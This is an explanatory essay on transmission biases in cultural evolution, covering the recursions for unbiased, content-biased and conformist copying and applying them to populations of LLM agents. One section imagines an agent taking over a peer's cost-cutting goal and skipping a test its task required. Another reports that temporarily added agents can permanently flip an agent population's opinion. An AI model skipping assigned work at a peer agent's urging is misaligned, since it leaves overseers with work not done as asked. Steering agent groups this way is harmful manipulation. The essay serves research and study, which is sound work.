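# Transmission biases in cultural evolution and among AI agents

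## How models of cultural evolution track what spreads

Cultural evolution is the study of how ideas, habits, words and skills become more or less common as individuals learn them from one another. Researchers call competing versions of a habit or idea cultural variants and track how many people hold each. People are more likely to copy what most others do, what successful or admired people do, and ideas that are easy to remember or clearly useful. Researchers call these tendencies transmission biases. AI agents, meaning language models that use tools to act over many steps, also read and reuse what other agents write, which raises the question of whether the same mathematics applies to them and to the goals they pursue.

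*Chapter 1 Unbiased transmission*, part of an online introduction to simulating cultural change, uses vegetarian and meat-eating diets as its example of two exclusive variants, though it acknowledges that pescatarians fit neither. Suppose that ten people in a community of a hundred are vegetarian and ninety eat meat, and that each month every resident looks around and settles on a diet. After ten years, everyone may be vegetarian, nobody may be, or the two diets may still coexist. Residents might choose vegetarian meals because they are cheaper, go along with the majority, or copy a resident who wins every race and eats no meat. Some may change diet after their own reading, without copying anyone. Luck also matters in a group of a hundred, because the vegetarian diet can disappear if nobody happens to notice the vegetarians for a month or two.

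### From one round of copying to the next

Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), and Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), took a method for answering such questions from population biology. In their models, p is the share of the population that holds a variant, here the vegetarian diet, so p = 0.1. Each model specifies exactly what a learner does on meeting other people, which makes it possible to calculate p′, the share after one round of copying. The formula that turns p into p′ is a recursion, so applying it again to its own output gives the share after two rounds, or after a hundred.

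McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, describe three preparatory steps. The modeller specifies the population (its size, its subdivisions and any migration), then the life cycle, including when learning happens, and then the variants that can compete. After writing the recursion, the modeller looks for equilibria, the shares at which p′ equals p. A population returns to a stable equilibrium after a small disturbance and moves away from an unstable one, so the stable equilibria are candidates for where the population ends up.

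These models deliberately leave out nearly everything about real people. A review of Boyd and Richerson's book in The New York Review of Books defends this practice by citing the experience of biologists, who found that building very complex models wasted their time. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026), a chapter on method, describes the choice as a trade-off between explanatory clarity and predictive specificity. Simple models are useful because they reveal consequences that intuition misses. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, people find it hard to predict the combined effect of individual decisions across a population. But a model can't be used to forecast what will happen in an actual village or group of agents until somebody has measured its parameters.

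### Copying without a preference

Under unbiased copying, also called proportional copying, a learner takes up each variant with a probability equal to its share among the people observed. Each resident picks one other at random and adopts that person's diet. The person picked is vegetarian with probability p, so the expected share next month is

p′ = p

and nothing pulls the diet up or down. *Model 1*, the first page of an online tutorial in simulating cultural evolution, illustrates this with 10,000 simulated agents: a variant that starts at 20% stays close to 20% for 200 rounds.

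The equation holds only on average. In a population of N learners, the share after one round varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/N). For p = 0.5, that is half a percentage point when N is 10,000 and five percentage points when N is 100. In one of the tutorial's runs with 100 agents, the share fell from 0.44 to 0.31 in a single round. Over enough rounds, these random changes, which geneticists call drift, carry one variant to 100%, where it stays because nobody is left to copy the other from. A variant's chance of taking over by drift equals its starting share, because the expected share never changes and the population must end up with only one variant. A vegetarian diet that starts with ten people in a hundred will therefore take over one time in ten even if no one prefers it. Because drift can produce agreement without any preference, agreement in a small group is weak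 evidence that anyone in it has a bias.

In the neutral model, people occasionally invent new variants, which then become more or less common through random copying alone. Baby names are the standard example, since parents mostly choose names they have met and occasionally coin one. According to *Model 1*, Bentley and colleagues (2004) found that changes in the popularity of baby names, dog breeds and archaeological pottery types were consistent with random copying. Parents can still have reasons for their choices, but if those reasons differ enough to cancel out, the overall pattern looks like random copying. Researchers who study biases use the neutral model mainly as a baseline. To support a claim of bias, they have to show that variants' shares moved further, or more steadily, than they would have by chance.

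Innovation can also have a direction. *Model 2*, from the same tutorial, contrasts genetic mutation, which is no likelier to help when help is needed, with new cultural variants, which may answer a specific problem or reflect a quirk of human cognition. If in each round a fraction m of the people without a variant hit on it by themselves, then

p′ = p + m(1−p).

The gain is largest at the start, when most people still lack the variant, so the curve climbs steeply and then flattens. A variant can reach everyone this way without anyone copying it.

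### The simplest bias

The learner may also have a preference. She observes two random people, her demonstrators. (The literature often calls them "models", which can be confused with equations or language models.) If both eat the same diet, she adopts it. If they differ, she picks the vegetarian diet with probability (1+B)/2, where B measures the strength of the bias. At B = 0 she is equally likely to pick either diet, at B = 1 she always picks the vegetarian diet, and a negative B favours meat. *Model 6* presents this scheme, following Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, with a mother and a father as the demonstrators.

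| Demonstrators | Chance of meeting them | Chance that the learner takes the variant | Product for p = 0.1, B = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold it | p² | 1 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.010 |
| One holds it | 2p(1−p) | (1+B)/2 | 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.108 |
| Neither holds it | (1−p)² | 0 | 0.81 × 0 = 0 |

Multiplying across each row and adding up gives p′ = p² + p(1−p)(1+B). Since p² + p(1−p) is just p, this simplifies to

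p′ = p + Bp(1−p).

With the numbers in the last column, the share of vegetarians rises from 0.1 to 0.118 in the first month. In the community of a hundred, that is 1.8 more vegetarians on average.

The factor p(1−p) comes from the mixed pairs. A preference does nothing for a learner who sees only one variant, and mixed pairs are scarce when the variant is very rare or nearly universal. Growth is therefore slow at first, fastest at p = 0.5, where the gain is B/4, and slow again at the end. Iterating the example, the diet passes one half in the twelfth round and 90% in the twenty-second. The recursion has equilibria at p = 0 and p = 1, and for any positive B only the second is stable, so in a very large population even a slight preference eventually carries a variant to everyone. (Conformist bias, which depends on how common a variant already is, behaves differently.)

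Anything that reduces the number of mixed pairs slows the spread. In one version of *Model 6*, a fraction *a* of couples match in their variant, which reduces the gain to B(1−*a*)p(1−p). With *a* = 0.4, the first round of the example ends at 0.111 instead of 0.118, and with *a* = 1 the bias has no effect.

A favoured variant can still die out while it is rare. In a large population, a single holder passes the variant on to 1 + B learners on average, but the number varies from round toround, roughly following a Poisson distribution. For B = 0.2, a variant that starts with one holder dies out about 69% of the time.

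*Model 3* produces the same recursion from a different rule. Each learner keeps her current variant, meets one random person, and switches with probability s if that person holds the favoured variant, which gives p′ = p + sp(1−p). The recursion therefore does not require two demonstrators, and one cannot infer the learners' rule from the curve.

There is some dispute about how much the adoption curve reveals. *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Henrich 2001) compared models with the S-shaped adoption curves that dominate research on how innovations spread. Models in which people learn only from their surroundings did not generally produce that shape. Models of biased transmission did, and a combined model did so only when biased transmission predominated. But *Model 3* cautions that many processes generate S-curves, sometimes including individual discovery without copying.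 An S-curve is expected under a transmission bias but is far from proof of one. Experiments that control what each learner sees provide better evidence.

Two further results from *Model 6* bear on groups whose members see a great deal of one another. In the first, a learner observes n people and takes up the favoured variant with probability s if at least one of them holds it, so that

p′ = p + (1−p)s[1 − (1−p)ⁿ].

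With p = 0.1, s = 0.2 and five demonstrators, the share after one round is 0.174, a gain about four times as large as with one demonstrator. The rule favours the variant, since a single exposure can convert a non-holder and holders never revert, but it shows why wide visibility speeds up the spread. The second result is that opposing pressures can leave a population mixed. In a simulation where parents discouraged smoking and peers encouraged it, the population settled with about 61% holding the variant the peers favoured.

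Most habits, including diet, vary by degree rather than coming in two kinds, and learners copy them with errors. Some critics have doubted on these grounds that culture can evolve in any useful sense. McElreath and Henrich answer with a model from Boyd and Richerson. The trait might be the number of meatless days a week. Each learner observes two demonstrators, misjudges each one's value by a random error with variance E, and adopts the average. If V is the variance of the trait in the population, then after one round V′ = (V + E)/2. Averaging reduces variation and errors add it until V settles at E, which leaves variation for a bias to act on. The derivation assumes that errors have no consistent direction. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, treats consistent change during transmission as a separate process.

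### What a learner can go by

In the derivation, B represented a liking for the diet itself. Henrich and McElreath (2003), in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, call this a content bias and distinguish it from context biases, in which the learner relies on how common a variant is or who holds it. ("Context" here is unrelated to a language model's context, discussed below.) Boyd and Richerson used older names that still appear in the literature.

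| Class | What the learner goes by | Biases in the class | Boyd and Richerson's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | What the variant says or does | Content bias | Direct bias |
| Context, frequency-based | How common the variant is | Conformist bias: taking up the majority variant with a probability greater than its share | Frequency-dependent bias |
| Context, source-based | Who holds the variant | Success bias (people who visibly do well), prestige bias (people to whom others defer), own-kind bias (people of one's own group) | Indirect bias |

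All of these are departures from unbiased copying, which is easy to forget with the second row. If nine in ten residents of a community eat meat, and a newcomer therefore eats meat with probability 0.9, the newcomer is copying without bias.

The classes describe what a learner responds to, but different classes can produce the same pattern of spread. In *Model 4*, learners choose demonstrators by their payoffs, which depend only on the variant each demonstrator holds. The resulting curve is almost identical to the one for content bias. If every vegetarian in the community is visibly healthier, nobody can tell from the monthly counts whether residents adopt the diet because of the diet itself or because they copy healthy people. An experimenter has to separate health from diet, for instance by showing learners a healthy meat-eater.

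### How one AI agent takes something from another

Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that AI systems are best modelled as a distinct cultural and social technology with its own dynamics, rather than as humanlike minds. It therefore makes sense to begin with the four main routes by which a variant can physically get from one agent to another.

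AI agents influence each other most directly through the context, the text a language model takes as input when it produces its next output. A message from one agent enters the receiver's context and can influence everything the receiver writes afterwards. The message does not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so its direct influence ends when the session ends or the message drops out of the context.

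Agents on a common project also leave each other files, such as plans, task lists and code comments. The writer and reader don't need to run at the same time, and many agents can read the same note. The record of who wrote a note can also be lost. An agent that finds an unsigned line in a planning document can't favor a successful or respected source, so only the line's content and perhaps the number of similar notes can influence it.

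Saved memory is text that an agent stores for its own later sessions. If an agent saves a summary of another agent's message, that summary enters its context again in a later session. The wording can change at each of these steps.

Training on another model's output works differently from the other three routes. Developers collect text from one model and adjust a second model's weights to make it more likely to produce similar text. The change affects every agent that runs on the second model, whatever is in the agent's context. Developers also choose and filter the training text, so their preferences influence what spreads by this route, alongside any bias in the models.

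Researchers in cultural evolution would call messages between running agents horizontal transmission (within a generation) and notes left for successors oblique transmission (from the previous generation, but not from parents). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* notes that oblique transmission allows traits to spread even when they reduce their bearers' fitness. By the same reasoning, a goal could spread among agents even if it made them worse at their assigned work.

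Two features of AI agents make p harder to measure. An operator can start fifty copies of an agent with its saved notes, which makes whatever the notes contain fifty times as common even though no agent has learned from another. Agents that run on the same model may well also arrive at the same aim independently when given the same task, as in the equation for directed innovation. Researchers can check for this independent convergence by running the same agents with the messages between them blocked. If the aim becomes just as common, copying did not cause it.

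### Four depths at which an agent can take over a goal

Agents often pass on only an answer or a turn of phrase. An agent that repeats another's solution to an arithmetic problem has not adopted a new goal. Tracking goals requires a finer scale, because an agent can adopt a goal more or less thoroughly. For example, an agent assigned to fix bugs in a program might read the notes of a second agent whose goal is to keep computing costs as low as possible.

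At the shallowest depth, the first agent only says that costs matter most in the project when asked, and it still fixes faults exactly as before. At the second depth, it aims to keep costs low during the current session and skips an expensive test that its task called for. At the third depth, it saves an instruction to its memory, and a new session that has never seen the second agent's notes keeps costs low from the start. At the fourth depth, developers have changed a model's weights by training it on records of such sessions, and an agent running on that model keeps costs low even with an empty memory and no mention of costs in its context.

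Only the last three are adopted goals, meaning aims that an agent takes over from another agent and acts on. Each of the four needs different evidence. Asking the agent is enough to establish a stated view. Detecting a session aim requires watching what the agent does, preferably where the new aim conflicts with the assigned task. The aim is a saved instruction if the behaviour continues in a fresh session and stops when the experimenter erases the memory. A change in the weights persists after the erasure. The evidence for a session aim can still be ambiguous, because an agent that economises at a colleague's request may only be helping, as it was built to do. Adoption is more likely if the agent also economises in matters the colleague never raised.

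Depth also affects how far a goal can spread, which a small addition to the recursion shows. Suppose that after each round of copying a fraction d of the holders lose the goal, because their sessions end and fresh agents without it take their place. Then

p′ = (1−d)[p + Bp(1−p)].

A rare goal now grows only if (1−d)(1+B) is greater than 1, so for B = 0.2, d must be below one sixth. If a quarter of the holders lose the goal each round, a goal held by 10% of the population falls to 8.9% after one round and keeps falling, even though every learner who sees both options still leans towards it. If only a tenth lose it, the goal settles at about 44% of the population. A goal held only in the current session can spread only if new agents adopt it faster than sessions end. Saving it to memory lowers d, and training it into the weights brings d close to zero for as long as the model stays in use.

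## Conformist bias and the advantage of the majority

A newcomer to a community where 60% of people eat meat has a conformist bias only if she takes up meat with a probability above 0.6. Boyd and Richerson's definition also covers minority behaviors, so where only 40% eat meat, a conformist takes it up with a probability below 0.4.

On a graph of the probability of adopting a variant against the variant's share, unbiased copying is the diagonal. Conformist bias is an S-shaped curve that lies below the diagonal when the share is under one half and above it when the share is over one half. This S is unrelated to the shape of an adoption curve, because the horizontal axis is share, not time.

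### Other things that people call conformity

Psychologists use "conformity" more loosely. *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context* (2014) applies the term to any positive relationship between how common a behaviour is and how likely an individual is to perform it, and calls Boyd and Richerson's stricter kind "hyper-conformity".

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, the best known on conformity, don't show conformist bias in the stricter sense. Asch asked people which of several lines matched a reference line, after his confederates had all named the same wrong one. Subjects who hardly ever made mistakes alone sometimes went along with the group. *Conformists and Mavericks* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2007) compared Asch's results with the formal definition. Three confederates make up three quarters of a group of four, so a conformist bias would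 require subjects to give the wrong answer more than 75% of the time. The rates in Asch's data all fell short of this standard. The subjects may still have had a conformist bias, because they could also see the right answer for themselves, so the experiment can't isolate how people respond to the size of a majority.

Detecting conformist bias requires comparing the probability that learners adopt a behaviour with the share of people who already have it. People copy a behaviour more often as it becomes more common even if they are unbiased or mildly biased against the majority. For example, if 60% of people eat meat and each learner takes it up with probability 0.57, most learners follow the majority, yet the majority shrinks.

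### The recursion with three demonstrators

Boyd and Richerson's simplest model gives each learner three randomly chosen demonstrators. If all three agree, she copies them. If they split two to one, an unbiased learner copies the majority with probability 2/3, and a conformist bias of strength D raises this to (2+D)/3. At D = 1, she always copies the majority of her sample.

| Demonstrators with the variant | Chance of meeting them | Chance that the learner takes the variant | Product for p = 0.6, D = 0.5 |
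|---|---|---|---|
| Three | p³ | 1 | 0.216 × 1 = 0.216 |
| Two | 3p²(1−p) | (2+D)/3 | 0.432 × 0.833 = 0.360 |
| One | 3p(1−p)² | (1−D)/3 | 0.288 × 0.167 = 0.048 |
| None | (1−p)³ | 0 | 0.064 × 0 = 0 |

Adding the products gives

p′ = p³ + p²(1−p)(2+D) + p(1−p)²(1−D).

The terms without D add up to p, as they must if copying without bias leaves the share alone. The terms with D are Dp²(1−p) − Dp(1−p)², which equals Dp(1−p)[p − (1−p)]. So

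p′ = p + Dp(1−p)(2p−1).

With D = 0.5, a share of 0.6 rises to 0.624 and a share of 0.4 falls to 0.376. As in the model of a simple preference, the factor p(1−p) reflects how often learners see both variants. The factor 2p−1 is the variant's lead over the other variant, and it is negative when the variant is in the minority.

There are equilibria at 0, 1/2 and 1, and the middle one is unstable for any positive D. With D = 0.5, a variant that starts at 60% passes 90% in the eighth round, and one that starts at 40% drops below 10% in the same round. Two communities that start just on either side of one half will therefore end up with opposite diets, and in a small community chance can determine the outcome. Rare variants are at a severe disadvantage because, when p is close to zero, each round multiplies the share by about 1−D. With D = 0.5, a new variant loses roughly half its holders every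 round.

The pull also grows with the number of people each learner observes. For any odd number of demonstrators the recursion becomes

p′ = (1−D)p + DM,

where M is the probability that most of the demonstrators have the variant. At p = 0.6, M is 0.648 with three demonstrators, 0.683 with five and 0.787 with fifteen. The same psychological bias therefore has more effect on learners who can see more of the population.

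When there are more than two variants, one can take over without starting in the majority. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* (2022) shows that with three demonstrators the initially most common variant takes over, so a diet followed by 40% of the population displaces three rivals with 20% each. With four or more demonstrators, a single conformity coefficient D may be too crude. Parents, for example, might respond quite differently to a name slightly more common than the others than to one that 80% of the children they know have.

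Conformity needs another definition for traits that vary by degree. Earlier models treated it as a preference for the average. If half of a community eats no meat and the other half eats it every day, a learner who conforms to the average eats meat on three or four days a week, which nobody else does. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (Denton, Feldman and Johannemann, 2026) instead defines conformity as a preference for clusters of common variants. Under many conditions, its model fits data on human decisions better than averaging models do.

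### Why conformity might evolve

The usual explanation for why natural selection would favour conformity, an exaggerated tendency to follow the majority, is that some other process often makes the better behaviour more common. Conformity amplifies whatever tendency already exists, so it helps in those cases and hurts when the worse behaviour is more common. Suppose that each person, by trial and error, finds the better of two tools with probability 0.6. Someone who copies a random person gets the better tool 60% of the time, while someone who copies the majority of fifteen people gets it 79% of the time. But if people choose the better tool only 40% of the time, someone who copies the majority of fifteen gets it just 21% of the time.

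In *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, Henrich and Boyd (1998) tested whether this advantage is large enough for the bias to evolve. They simulated populations divided into two to five large groups, each living in one of two environments that favoured different behaviours. In every generation, individuals copied members of the previous generation, tried to work out the right behaviour for themselves, and sometimes migrated. Those with the wrong behaviour were less likely to survive. Genes controlled how much individuals relied on copying and how strong their conformist bias was, with twenty possible values for each. At the start, 99.99% of individuals relied entirely on their own learning and had no conformist bias.

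The simulations were partly a response to the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, who had pointed out that after a sudden change in the environment, the newly useful behaviour is rare, and conformists would suppress it. Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations, varying the rates of environmental change and migration, the number of groups and the accuracy of individual learning. D evolved to nearly its maximum when the environment had an 80% to 98% chance of staying the same from one generation to the next. It stayed above 0.8 until that chance fell to about 60%, then collapsed.

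Conformity survived frequent change largely because individuals in those simulations copied less when the environment was less stable. They relied on copying 67% of the time when the environment had a 98% chance of staying the same, but only 20% of the time when that chance was 70%. Individual learning could therefore re-establish the right behaviour after a change, and those who did copy still gained by following the majority. The conformist bias was weaker where individual learning was nearly useless or nearly perfect. It was also weaker without migration, but 2% migration per generation was enough to restore it.

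In their simulations with some migration, Henrich and Boyd never saw a heavy reliance on copying evolve without a strong conformist bias. They infer that conformity is probably an important part of human learning, since people obviously copy a great deal. I trust this inference less than the simulations, because the simulated learners' only alternative to conformist copying was random copying, and they couldn't look for the people who were doing best.

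Later models are less favourable to very strong conformity. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (Manning, Thompson and Morgan, 2024) cites work by Whitehead and Richerson in which conformity strengthened during stable periods until populations could no longer adapt to change and tended towards extinction. Conformity can also harm learners who differ from their demonstrators. In *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2016), conformity helps a learner if the same behaviour is best for her and her demonstrators, but harms her if her best option is rare among them.

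### How conformity keeps groups different

Henrich and Boyd also wanted to explain why neighbouring groups stay different despite constant contact. Their example is the Nuer and the Dinka in southern Sudan, who raised cattle in similar environments with the same technology. The Dinka kept about nine cows per bull and the Nuer about two. The Nuer began conquering Dinka land after 1820, and more than a century later none of the Nuer had become Dinka. The land itself does not easily explain this.

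Unbiased copying can't maintain such differences. If 5% of learners in one group take their beliefs from another group of equal size, the gap between the groups shrinks by 5% per generation, the figure that Henrich and Boyd give. If both groups borrow at this rate, it shrinks by 10%. Conformity counteracts this because each group's majority variant regains the share it lost through mixing. With D = 0.5 and 5% borrowing both ways, the recursion settles with a variant at about 91% in one group and 9% in the other. Once borrowing exceeds roughly 7%, however, the difference becomes unstable and both groups end up with the same variant.

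Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that conformity is only one possible explanation. Groups may have found different solutions to the same problem and be unable to switch easily, or they may punish people who break local norms.

### Experiments on human learners

To measure D, an experimenter needs learners who can see little besides how common each option is. Efferson and colleagues created these conditions with 70 students in Zürich, who repeatedly chose between a "red" and a "blue" technology. Payoffs were random, but they averaged about 38 points for one colour and about 30 for the other. In each group, five students saw their own payoffs after every choice. Another six or seven saw only how those five had chosen, and didn't learn their own earnings until the end. Everyone played six blocks of 25 rounds, and the better colour could change between blocks.

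Among the students who saw their payoffs, the proportion choosing the better colour rose by about 30 percentage points over a block. Of the 40 students who could only copy, 28 said afterwards that they had tended to follow the majority. The copiers' choices fitted the conformist model closely, with an estimated D of 0.38. At that value, a student chooses red about 75% of the time when three of the five demonstrators chose it and about 88% of the time when four did, compared with 60% and 80% under unbiased copying.

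The other 12 mostly ignored the demonstrators' choices. Fitting the model to them gives a D of −0.48, but the fit is so poor that this estimate means little. The paper calls these students mavericks. They earned less because the majority was usually right, and stronger conformity went with higher earnings across all 40 students. Following the majority never hurt on average in this experiment, so the results can't show whether the conformists understood that the majority was informative or would have followed it anyway.

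It is much less clear whether people have a *general* conformist bias. Eriksson, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Points in Current Theory of Conformist Social Learning*, reviewed the evidence and theory and found strong support for such a bias in neither. They argue that conformists and random copiers can usually coexist, and that the value of culture depends more on people's ability to judge variants than on how they respond to a variant's frequency. In their own study, which used short written scenarios, people's learning strategies seemed to vary with context.

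Later research answers part of this critique. Hong's *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution* cites models in which conformity does better than unbiased copying when there are many variants or the population is large. Manning and colleagues cite experimental evidence of conformist copying in adults from Muthukrishna and colleagues (2016) and from Morgan and colleagues, whose participants conformed even though they knew the environment might change.

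Other results give less support for a conformist bias. Manning and colleagues cite one study of adults that found no conformist copying. They also describe a study in which children aged three and four went against the majority unless it was unanimous, while seven-year-olds conformed strongly. Another study found no significant conformity until the early teens. Hong similarly notes that adults usually respond to information about frequency, but not always in a conformist way. I think the evidence supports a conformist bias in many people when they have little other information, but not a single value of D for everybody.

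Groups can also become more uniform without any conformist bias. In *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* (2012), participants could either write or draw on cards. They copied each option in proportion to how common it was, or more weakly, and slightly preferred writing. The paper predicts that if a display started with only drawings and participants in each new session saw a random selection of cards from the previous one, writing would rise to roughly 80%. An observer who saw only the final display might well attribute this to conformity.

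### A preferred variant can still lose

Real variants usually differ in appeal as well as in frequency. It is easy to add a content preference to the three-demonstrator model. Whenever the demonstrators disagree, let the preference raise the learner's chance of taking the favoured variant by B/3. Summing over the two mixed samples adds Bp(1−p), the gain from a simple preference, and the full recursion becomes

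p′ = p + p(1−p)[B + D(2p−1)].

The direction of change depends on the square bracket, which is zero at

p = 1/2 − B/(2D).

This is the tipping point, and it equals 0.3 when B = 0.1 and D = 0.25, so a variant that everyone mildly prefers still dies out if it starts below 30%. It falls to 19.2% after one round if it starts at 20%, and rises to 41.2% if it starts at 40%. It declines from a low start because a learner who sees one holder among three demonstrators adopts it with probability 0.283, compared with 0.333 under unbiased copying. Her preference is too weak to offset her reluctance to join a minority.

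Stronger conformity raises the tipping point, which is 40% at D = 0.5 and approaches 50% as D increases. If B is at least as large as D, there is no tipping point above zero and the preferred variant can spread from any starting share. Conformity also protects unpopular habits. Under the same formula and the original numbers, a variant that people mildly dislike will take over if it starts above 70%.

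In a finite population, chance can push a variant past the threshold it needs to spread. In a community of 100 people, 25% of them vegetarian, random copying alone typically changes the vegetarian share by about four percentage points per round, so one or two favorable rounds may be enough. An outside party can also push a variant past the threshold, for instance by starting more copies of an AI agent that already has it.

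The tipping point explains why a moderate D may be best for the learners. In Hong's model, which combines conformity with attention to payoffs, an intermediate level of conformity can evolve. Learners with this level of conformity resist rare low-payoff variants but still allow a high-payoff variant to take over.

### When learners misjudge the majority

The recursions so far assume that learners respond to an accurate count of the people they observe. In practice, learners have to infer what is normal from a limited number of observations, and their expectations can influence the inference. Two of Manning's co-authors, Morgan and Thompson, included this influence in an earlier model of conformity. They found that even weak biases of this kind made conformity less able to sustain traditions, and in many cases unable to sustain them at all.

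Suppose that everyone wants to eat meat on as many days a week as the average person does, and that the average is five. Before observing anyone, they also expect the average to be about two. If each learner weights this expectation at 5% and her observations at 95%, she estimates the average at 4.85. Everyone makes the same error, so 4.85 becomes the new average for the next learners. After 14 rounds the average has moved about halfway to two, and after 50 rounds it is about 2.2, even though everyone has been trying to conform.

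The same thing can happen with two exclusive variants. Conformity is weak when nearly everyone agrees, because few learners see a mixed sample, but biased inference can affect learners even when all their demonstrators do the same thing. Suppose that in each round a fraction u of the learners who would have adopted the traditional variant adopt its rival instead, and that no errors occur in the other direction. In the three-demonstrator model, the tradition collapses if u exceeds about D/8. With D = 0.25, an error rate of just over 3% per round is enough, even if everyone starts with the traditional variant.

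Strong conformity can still protect a tradition, but Manning and colleagues consider it unlikely that people conform that strongly. They also note that researchers have reported conformist copying in primates, birds and fruit flies, which rarely have lasting group traditions of the human kind. But their argument depends on biases that all groups share, and they expect such biases to be fairly weak for most specific tasks. Estimating how quickly a particular tradition would erode requires measuring both the bias and the strength of conformity.

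Manning and colleagues also examined what might keep traditions alive despite biased inference. Copying successful people helped, but it could sustain differences between groups only where different behaviour worked best in their environments. Arbitrary differences, such as styles of dress, lasted when people were better off following the local norm because their group rewarded those who complied, punished those who didn't, or cooperated more easily with people who shared it.

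## Majority following in populations of AI agents

In laboratory experiments, most of the AI models tested have shown a conformist bias, choosing the majority's opinion more often than its share would predict. But on a public wiki that thousands of agents used in May and June 2026, agents took up pages, names and words roughly in proportion to how common they were. Giordano De Marzo and David Garcia of the University of Konstanz worked on studies of both kinds, so rival methods or loyalties probably don't explain the difference.

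### Fifty agents and a list of opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated populations of 50 agents. All agents in a population ran on the same model, and each supported one of two opinions. At each step, the program picked one agent at random and showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' current opinions, each under a random name. The agent had to reply with the opinion it wanted to support. It had no memory of earlier steps, couldn't see its own previous answer, and got no reward for agreeing. The experiment covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as renewable energy versus fossil fuels, but a few were harmless, such as tea versus coffee.

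The study describes the population by m, the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting opinion B. A split of 60 to 40 gives m = 0.2, and in terms of the share p used so far, m = 2p − 1. For almost all models and opinion pairs, the probability that an agent chose A fitted the same curve:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m+h)] + 1}.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The number β measures how sharply agents respond to a majority's lead, and at β = 0 they choose at random. The number h is the model's own leaning, which has the same effect as adding h to the lead the agent sees, so an agent with h = 0.2 is undecided when A is behind by 40 to 60.

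| Share supporting A | Chance of choosing A if β = 1, h = 0 | If β = 2, h = 0 | If β = 2, h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 27% | 12% | 23% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 83% |
| 75% | 73% | 88% | 94% |
| 90% | 83% | 96% | 98% |

When h is zero and this curve is plotted against p, its slope at an even split is β. Unbiased copying has a slope of 1, so a β above 1 produces the S-shape of conformist bias. If β is 1 or less, agents adopt the majority option with a probability no higher than its share of the population, and any lead shrinks over time.

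A β of 2 is close to what Efferson and colleagues found among the students in Zürich who tended to follow the majority. When three or four out of five others choose an option, an agent with this β picks it 69% or 92% of the time, compared with about 75% and 88% for those students. Unlike individuals in Boyd and Richerson's model, an agent with a β of 2 that sees only A still picks B about 2% of the time, so a population settles just short of full agreement.

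### How a population gets stuck

The last column of the table describes agents that lean towards A, meaning that they favour A when they see an even split. A population of them that starts evenly split ends up with about 99% supporting A. But if only 25% support A at the start, each agent chooses A just 23% of the time, so support falls and settles at about 6%. The tipping point is at about 28% initial support.

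A strong enough leaning rules this out. At an equilibrium, m = tanh[β(m+h)]. Raising h lifts the curve until the low equilibrium and the tipping point merge and disappear. At that value of h, the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it, so its slope there is 1. That condition is β(1−m²) = 1, which gives m = −√(1−1/β), and putting this back into the first equation gives the largest leaning that still allows a population to get stuck:

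h = √(1−1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1−1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h = 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. An agent with that leaning chooses its favoured opinion 74% of the time when the others are evenly split. For β = 3, the limit rises to 0.43, and the corresponding figure is 93%. Agents that follow majorities strongly can therefore remain stuck with an opinion that they lean heavily against.

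De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h for each model and opinion pair. The share of pairs inside this boundary was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini, which the paper also calls ChatGPT. They tested the boundary on 20 random pairs per model by starting populations with 95% of agents on the less favoured side. It correctly separated the pairs whose populations stayed there from those whose populations recovered.

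Populations of Gemma agents show both kinds of behaviour. Given "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards self-identification when support was evenly split at the start. When only 10% supported it at the start, virtually every run ended with agreement on biological sex classification. Given renewable energy and fossil fuels, they moved to renewable energy from any starting point. Populations of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, never got stuck on the gender pair, so neither the topic nor the model alone determines the outcome.

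Adding agents temporarily can have a lasting effect on a population. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported the less favoured side of the gender pair to a population of 50, and removed them after the 50 had changed sides. The 50 did not change back. For "renewable energy" and "non-renewable energy", even 225 such agents shifted the population only while they were present.

The curve shows how 35 agents can move a majority of 50. Suppose that β = 2 and h = 0.2, and that all 50 start out supporting A and update once per round. In the first round, they see A leading by 50 to 35, and 82% choose A again. The lead is now gone, and in the next four rounds A's share of the 50 falls to 66%, 47%, 27% and 13%. It levels off at around 5%, far below the 28% that A would need to recover once the 35 have left.

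The paper calls such outcomes "collective misalignment", meaning only that a population holds a different opinion from the one it reaches from an even start, so a population that favours tea can count as misaligned. The leaning h also comes from agents that were reading a list, so it may differ from what the same model would answer without one. Even for the same model, the boundary depends on how the list is introduced. Five introductions all produced the same S-shape, but the fitted values shifted enough that a pair could fall inside the boundary with one introduction and outside it with another.

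### Larger groups and other models

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) first reported the curve, without h, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. Their agents chose between two options and had no reason to prefer either. Groups of 50 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement, while groups running on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

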